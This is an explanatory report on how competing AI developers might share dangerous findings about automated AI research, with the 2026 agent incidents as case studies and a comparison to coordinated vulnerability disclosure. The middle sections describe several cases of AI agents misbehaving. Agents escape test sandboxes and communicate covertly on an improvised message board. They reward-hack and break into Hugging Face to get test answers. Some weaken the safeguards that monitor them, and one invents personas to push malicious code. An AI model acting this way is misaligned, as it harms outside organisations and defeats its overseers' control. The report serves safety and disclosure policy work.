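# Sharing dangerous findings about automated AI research among competing developers

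## What would one AI developer need to tell its rivals?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now work this way every day, and each learns things the others don't know. For example, one might learn that an agent got out of a test environment or that research has begun to speed up. Some of this knowledge concerns serious risks, and the people best able to use it often work for a competitor.

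The idea behind the worry is older than the industry. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring on an "intelligence explosion". The current term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Automation need not lead that far. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with company researchers, officials and forecasters. They described four ways things could go:

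- AI takes over a growing fraction of the work and the gains compound, so that a productivity boost of perhaps 20% becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold.
- The same loop starts but fizzles, because each round of research yields too little to power the next.
- AI speeds up some activities, such as coding, while the ones it can't do set the overall pace. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law.
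- Human researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work, which AI can't yet do.

The participants did not agree on which is most likely, and Toner and colleagues doubt that early data will resolve the disagreement. For example, if models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one camp will see a limit on their intelligence, while the other will see bad software tooling that someone will soon fix.

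Most of the participants agreed on two dangers of fast automation. People would understand less of the research, because AI systems would produce more of it and leave less time for review, and they would have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. The Decoder quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing a version of this in which rare cases of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

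### How far the automation has gone

Three developers published figures or findings in the second half of 2026, and it is tempting to line them up.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

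OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers delegate to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Some of the increase could therefore come from people learning what agents are good at.

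In October, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in research as a whole, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was automating some components of the work, and humans remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI contributes a great deal to each new model while the slowest human steps hold the total pace near its old trend. Research may also have sped up in the six weeks between the statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more loosely in the interview than the safety team did in its report.

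These results can't be converted into one another. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research work, OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to delegate, and Google's finding is about speed. If a company's staff delegated almost nothing, its agents could succeed at every task they were given while AI led only 2% of its research. Anthropic and OpenAI also used different standards of independence. Claude could lead a task while a person supervised, whereas OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished unaided.

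The share of work an AI leads is also different from the speed-up it produces. If the 26% of work Claude led took no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, then by Amdahl's law the research would run 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervision takes time.

### What only the developer can see

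All of these are companies' accounts of themselves, and outsiders can check them only in part. Toner and colleagues sorted the possible indicators of automation into three groups, of which the first two are at least partly open to outsiders: tests of broad abilities, such as completing long or messy tasks, and benchmarks of specific research skills. But outsiders can run these only on models they have access to, and developers often use new models internally before releasing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an evaluation nonprofit that tests public models, also warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. In January 2026, Toner's group at CSET knew of no benchmarks for the most senior research skills, proposing ideas and setting direction. Realistic ones would need training code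 and records of past experiments, which companies keep private.

The third group consists of signs inside the companies:

- how a company splits its spending, for instance between experiments that people designed and experiments that AI designed;
- whom it hires and lays off;
- how large and difficult the tasks are that staff delegate to AI, and how often a person has to step in;
- whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI absorbs the old;
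- how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one;
- how fast training methods are improving, which a company can track by the computing power it needs to reach a fixed score;
- what its researchers say about working with the models.

Hiring leaves some traces in public, but outsiders depend on the company for the rest. Toner and colleagues marked the last two items as both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect, so difficulty of measurement is not the main obstacle. They said that what companies release is incomplete because companies have little incentive to spend effort gathering the data, the data can be commercially sensitive, and a company may prefer to publish whatever supports the story it is telling investors. Their worst case is a large acceleration that happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside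 the company.

OpenAI has since published the record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before any further training, and Anthropic published its own in response on 4 December. Even then, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "labs rarely share this kind of data". EconoTimes reported that OpenAI has also renewed a proposal that all AI labs publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

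People inside the companies have asked for more than published indicators. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub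 Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Any such pacing would depend on rivals knowing something about each other's position, but the statement does not say what they should tell one another. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) had gone a little further, arguing that frontier labs should share safety research and what they learn about new risks, though the latter covers very different things.

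### Five kinds of dangerous finding

Software security has faced a similar problem for decades, and some of its terms apply here. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a software flaw first to those who can fix it and then, after an agreed time, to the public. The embargo is the period in between, when those who know of the flaw keep it secret. A coordinator is a third party that passes the finding from its discoverer to those affected and manages the timing.

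An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. For example, a description of an unpatched software flaw helps the vendor fix it but also helps attackers exploit it.

A dangerous finding is anything an AI developer learns that bears on serious risk. Many such findings are also trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Five kinds are worth separating because they differ in who can act on them and how much a developer gives away by sharing them.

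**Incidents and near misses.** An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but somebody stopped it or it did no harm. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Once the victim knows about such a break-in, it can fix the vulnerability, and any developer that runs similar tests can check whether its own agents would stay within the test environment. OpenAI attributed a 77% rise in contributions to safety and alignment work between January and September partly to the aftermath, which suggests that the knowledge was useful. An incident is rarely a trade secret. The design of the test or the abilities of an unreleased model may be, but a developer can usually give the warning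 without revealing them. By disclosing an incident, the developer risks damaging its reputation and perhaps being sued.

**Warning signs of acceleration.** A warning sign is a measurement or observation that suggests, before any incident occurs, that risk is rising. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's scores on an index of clearly defined tasks were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They had no controlled experiment, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible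 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. A rival that knew this could look for the same pattern in its own data and strengthen oversight before handing more work to agents, and a government could start preparing. The number alone is a weak trade secret, because a competitor could learn from it that heavy use of AI in research seems to help, but not how to get the same benefit.

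A developer would need to share results showing that a research task can now be automated. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Other developers can use a result like this to decide which work needs closer human review, and forecasters can use it to judge how near full automation is. A competitor can also use it to stop paying people for that task. Even without the method, such a result is partly a trade secret, because knowing that something works saves a rival the work of finding out. Anthropic let this one become public, so presumably it thought the competitive harm was small or the publicity useful.

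**Failures of safeguards.** On 20 October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. This was also an incident, but the useful part for other developers is the weak point in the safeguard. Such a failure can be hard to notice, because a drop in alarms could also mean that the model is behaving better. Any developer that lets agents work on its internal code can respond by checking whether those agents can change the systems that monitor them. The finding has almost no value as a trade secret. Of the five kinds of finding, this is the most like a software flaw, because a rival that hears of it can fix something. Like a software flaw, it can also be an information hazard, since a description of how to get past a misuse filter helps criminals as much as engineers.

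**Methods that produced a speed-up.** The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights into pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those are the insights a competitor would most want, and it could use them immediately to speed up its own research. They would not reveal any problem for it to fix. An evaluator or a government office could use them more safely, to judge how quickly research is likely to move. Such methods are trade secrets, and if faster automation is itself dangerous, they are also information hazards. A developer may therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold them. Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR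 had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is consistent with either reason.

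## How did word of the 2026 agent incidents reach other developers?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Rivals learned of these incidents mainly from public announcements, though some of the news came through a testing firm that all three companies had hired. The posts announcing the incidents don't mention any private warnings between developers.

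### The warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

The best-documented case began two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately during training runs started leaving notes for one another in May, using an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some had also exploited the service to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

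On 27 June a security alert led staff to what had become an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use then crashed the service on 4 July. Responders investigating the crash found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI cut off the agents' access, and on 6 July it reported a flaw the agents had exploited to JFrog, the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day, before the leaders handling the crash understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

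JFrog seems to have been the first outsider to hear anything, and it heard about a software flaw. A vendor can repair a flaw, but that doesn't stop agents from looking for new ones. By 8 July, OpenAI's agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

### What OpenAI released, and what a rival could do with it

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network started the investigation that connected that activity to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

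Other developers then got the story in instalments:

- **21 July.** OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. A rival could search its own test records for models that had reached the internet.
- **28 July.** An update to the same post named the software that contained the flaw. A developer that used it could isolate it or press the maker for a fix.
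- **5 August.** At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI researchers described the message board, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported. Rivals could now check whether their own agents were leaving messages for one another in shared services.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its technical report and an analysis of how training had contributed. Rivals could look for the same causes in their own training runs.

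People at other companies noticed the gaps. On 24 July, John Schulman of Thinking Machines publicly asked OpenAI for a detailed transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). He wanted to know whether the "top-level agent" knew about the hacking, or whether its values had drifted apart from those of its subagents. This was a sensible guess from what was public, but what had mainly happened turned out to be quite different, so a safeguard designed around that guess would have monitored for the wrong thing.

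The August analysis was the most useful release for a rival that wanted to prevent a repeat. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company traced the behaviour to four patterns:

- **Reward hacking**, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had then reinforced it.
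- **Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.
- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.
- **Agents adopting goals from one another.** Some stopped working on their own task and pursued whatever might help the group.

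Any developer can act on this without learning how the break-in worked. It can find the tasks in its tests that no model has solved and give agents an acceptable way to abandon them. It can also check whether covert communication becomes more common as training goes on. OpenAI noticed these trends only when it reviewed old runs with better monitoring, so a rival that has seen nothing unusual may not have looked in the right way.

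### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI had asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised the results. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

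The attack started on 8 July with one agent that had decided its task had no legitimate solution. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and they quickly found a general way to obtain the test's answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they spent much of their later work making the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

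METR and Redwood described a large group that formed because separate agents could read one another's notes, a risk that testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal. A company that read only the July announcement might instead have concluded that it needed to stop a single very capable agent from escaping.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI widened their access to data in mid-August after they pointed out gaps, according to the full report by METR (2026) and Redwood. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement did not cover the message boards of May and June, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. Outsiders therefore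 have only OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed before July and what they did about it.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta found further incidents

Anthropic states in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement prompted its investigation. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April.

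Anthropic searched for failures like OpenAI's and found a different kind. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet, so Claude could reach real companies without breaking out of anything. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that there was no connection. For much of the time, Claude thought the real companies it found were part of the exercise, but one older model continued after recognising that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so without the search these incidents could have stayed unknown for much longer.

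Rivals already had a more general warning. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies before July. Yet Anthropic did this search only after a competitor described one concrete break-in. This is only one case, but it suggests that a specific account of one failure is more likely to make people check than a list of many.

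The news then spread through Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations about the misconfiguration on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Irregular had not known about the problem either. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's tests, and that one model had broken into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Irregular presumably checked its other clients' tests after hearing from Anthropic, though it has not published a timeline. If so, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led, through Anthropic and the contractor they shared, to the discovery eight days later of another incident involving OpenAI's own models.

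Irregular also communicated about related incidents at other labs. OpenAI didn't say when, so it may have heard about Anthropic's incidents privately the day before Anthropic published or only afterward. Neither company mentioned a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body.

It is less clear how word reached Meta. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in The Information, first reported the breach, citing unnamed sources. Meta confirmed it on 5 August, and a spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). That suggests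 word came through the contractor, but Meta's statement gave no date. It also doesn't show whether Meta had started its own search after reading OpenAI's or Anthropic's post, or whether it would have gone public without the leak. On 7 August US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a timeline that would settle the first of these questions, including when it detected the activity and when it notified those affected.

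A fourth group of incidents came to light independently. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its own systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent invented people to try to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

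AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, and its ordinary security monitoring caught the problem. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and the public on 4 August. Because it was testing both companies' models side by side, it could also see that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left in public, which neither developer could easily have seen alone.

A shared evaluator can spread word of a problem among developers only if it discloses what it knows. Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides the three known ones, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. When it published its findings later in August, it wrote of "several" and "a handful" of cases without giving a total. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist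 Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Other developers could learn from the post that test environments need rechecking, but not how often they had failed. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and raised its own count to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

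### How long rivals waited

The table shows the time from the day somebody at the developer or evaluator recognised the behaviour to the day any competitor could read about it.

| Finding | Recognised | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents were using an unauthorised message board | about 26 May, by an OpenAI team | 5 August | about 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | 21 July | 1 day |
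| Claude models had broken into three organisations | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against outsiders in an AISI test | 28 July, by AISI | 4 August | 7 days |
| An OpenAI model had broken into a website during an Irregular test | by 29 July, by Irregular | 4 August | at least 6 days |
| A Meta model had broken into a company during an Irregular test | date not public | 5 August | unknown |

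Companies usually went public within about a week of understanding that their agents had broken into someone else's systems. Most of the delay came before they discovered the break-ins. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for roughly three months, then became public six days after it was discovered. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations handle software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long detection took and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

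The message board is the exception, because part of OpenAI knew about it in May. If OpenAI had told its competitors on 27 June, when responders connected the security alert to the message board, Anthropic might have started its search almost four weeks sooner. That would have been too late for its April incident, but perhaps early enough to find the faulty test environment before Irregular used it for more runs. But OpenAI did not yet consider the message board serious, and its own responders saw no need to stop the test that day. Its competitors would have received a report that some agents were passing notes.

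A prompt public warning can fail to change what people do. AISI's exercise started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in a real attack. AISI ran that model and others with open internet access, the developers' cyber-misuse filters turned off, and no monitoring designed to watch the test live. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

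### What the failure cost OpenAI

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and delayed other frontier training. Reuters reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach.

That request would probably have come even if OpenAI had been less open, because its role was unlikely to stay hidden for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could more easily have kept quiet about the missed signals in May and June. Its account of them is among the most useful things it gave other developers, but a lawyer at another lab would notice that it could also help anyone trying to show that the company should have seen the attack coming.

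Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, since the victims it reached hadn't detected anything. It told them, then published, and urged other labs to do similar reviews. But it did so nine days after OpenAI became the first to admit such a failure, and it could point out that its own case was milder. It's hard to know whether Anthropic would have been as forthcoming if it had been first.

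## How does coordinated disclosure of software flaws work, and how long should a secret last?

Software companies have a routine for giving a competitor bad news. On 30 October 2026 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, reported one in Apple's macOS. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows the product, the date and a deadline of 28 January 2027, but nothing about the flaw itself. A case like this goes through six steps:

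1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds the flaw and shows that it matters, often by writing a small program that triggers it.
2. **Report.** The researcher privately sends a technical description to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) and states when the details will become public.
3. **Confirmation.** The vendor reproduces the problem and decides how serious it is. If the vendor refuses to fix it, Project Zero publishes the details along with an assessment of the refusal.
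4. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch. Project Zero's researchers often suggest code, and they have caught patches that were incomplete or that introduced a second flaw.
5. **Release.** The vendor sends out the patch and users install it. If the flaw is in a component such as a chip driver, other companies first have to build the patch into their own products.
6. **Public detail.** The researcher publishes the technical description. By then the flaw usually has a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws.

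If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, a government-funded centre in the United States that has done this work since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check each report and may decline to help if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. Otherwise they contact the vendor and start planning when to publish. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the whole process as repeatedly asking who else to tell until there is no one left.

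### Why the discoverer sets a deadline

People who found flaws used to disagree bitterly about when to publish them. Supporters of full disclosure published everything immediately so that users could protect themselves and the vendor couldn't ignore the problem, but attackers could read it too. Vendors wanted everyone to keep quiet until a patch was ready, which let them decide how long that took.

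In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise in a post to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws. It would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the programs that show how to use a flaw in an attack.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to disclose flaws. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. These delays are unsurprising because a vendor pays the engineers who write the patch, while its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, presented in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a public body chooses how long to protect the vendor from publicity, and the vendor chooses when to patch. Left alone, the vendor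 patches later than would be best for society, so the public body can improve the outcome by shortening that period.

A researcher can't order a vendor to write a patch, but can gain some leverage by setting a deadline after which they will publish the flaw even if it is unfixed. The deadline works only if the vendor believes the researcher will publish. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch, and it had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

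Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws it publishes. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products. Project Zero's defence is that it applies one published rule to every vendor, including Google. Until its reports become public, it also normally shares them within Google only with a few security engineers who work with the team. An AI developer that reported on its rivals would face the same suspicion and would probably need similar rules.

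### How long vendors get

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard.

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero used a rule known as "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing the details. For example, if Apple released a patch on day 20, the details came out on day 50. If no patch arrived, they came out on day 90. A vendor could get an extension if it committed to releasing a patch within the following two weeks. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

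In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the report and names the vendor, the product and the deadline. Willis (2025) said the announcements were mainly for companies that build other vendors' components into their own products, because these companies often didn't know a fix was coming. He called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Schneier liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic.

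### Do deadlines speed up patches?

Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during the two-week extension. Only 60 became public without a patch. Of the 298 flaws still unfixed at day 90, four out of five were fixed within the next two weeks, which suggests that vendors were timing their work to the deadline.

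However, these figures have no comparison group. Project Zero says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, but vendors had other reasons to take security more seriously in that period. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fixed the flaws it reported ahead of flaws reported without a deadline. Some of the speed therefore came from delaying other repairs, which may have been more urgent.

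Arora and a different group of colleagues provided better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), which compared patch times for flaws before and after they became public. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports the idea that publicity makes vendors patch sooner, though the study measured the effect of publication rather than the threat of it.

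It is less clear that publicity leads vendors to write safer software in the first place. In the mid-2000s, Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no good data showing that embarrassing vendors had this effect.

### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

An embargo protects people only while nobody else knows about the flaw. Rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw, can end that protection at any time, and the vendor may never learn of it.

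Two research groups tried to measure rediscovery in 2017. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that outsiders find about 6% of flaws within a year. A Harvard team put the figure at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The Harvard team then found errors in its own data and described them in *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017). Some apparent rediscoveries in Google's Chrome browser were automatic reports from Google's own testing system, or repeat reports from one person.

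*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) is the team's revised paper, published after they checked the Chrome records by hand. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) were independently rediscovered at least once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Android phones. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but OpenSSL kept poor records. Those records even omit that two teams independently found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other.

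The two groups also studied different kinds of flaws. RAND looked at a private collection kept for use in attacks, while the Harvard team looked at flaws reported to vendors. Flaws that are easy to find are more likely to be reported twice, so the Harvard rate could be higher even if both groups measured correctly. RAND's figure is hard to check because its data are closed, as the security company Flashpoint complained. The Harvard data are incomplete because attackers don't report the flaws they find.

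The timing of rediscovery matters as much as the rate when setting a deadline. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Given the overall rediscovery rate for those two products, about 8% of flaws had a second finder within 30 days and at most another 5% had one later. So even before AI, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would have avoided only the smaller part of the measured risk.

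### What AI did to the deadlines in 2026

By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries in the CVE list for 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". Google counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026).

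Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, which says the share has stayed stable. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gave a similar figure for flaws found by AI. But a stable share of twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

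Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), more than 99% of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found were still unpatched when the company announced the discoveries in the spring. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that some of the high- and critical-severity flaws the company reported more than 90 days ago are past its disclosure deadline and still not public. Anthropic has given the maintainers another 30 days. This is presumably safer for users than publishing a large batch of unfixed flaws, but vendors have less reason to hurry if the discoverer doesn't enforce its deadline.

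At the same time, secrets have become harder to keep. In August the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy received a private report of a flaw that someone had used a Claude model to find in cohttp, an open-source library for web software. He posted a proposed fix in public, and within about ten minutes somebody was probing his website for that type of flaw (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*).

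Attackers scan for this type of flaw all the time, so the timing could have been a coincidence. His own experiment is more worrying. He told an AI agent roughly what kind of problem to look for, and it found several related flaws and wrote a working attack in under a minute. Similarly, in an older experiment that he cites, an agent based on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions and 7% when it didn't.

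*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's conclusion that existing embargo practices don't look compatible with this speed. The speed also weakens Willis's assurance about early announcements, though Project Zero reveals less than Madhavapeddy told his agent. Its list names only a product, such as macOS, which is not much of a clue.

In November Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines:

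| Organisation | Earlier limit | New limit | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 45 days | may publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely patch | 90 days in total now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | from January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

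Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero's 30-day delay for installing patches had stopped making sense. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay mostly created "a false sense of secrecy". The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one is fixed. It will now publish on the set date regardless.

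Anthropic argued that when one model can find a flaw, another model can increasingly find it too. It reported that the rate of such rediscovery was rising, but neither Anthropic nor Project Zero gave a number. The best public figures still date from 2017 and probably understate the current risk.

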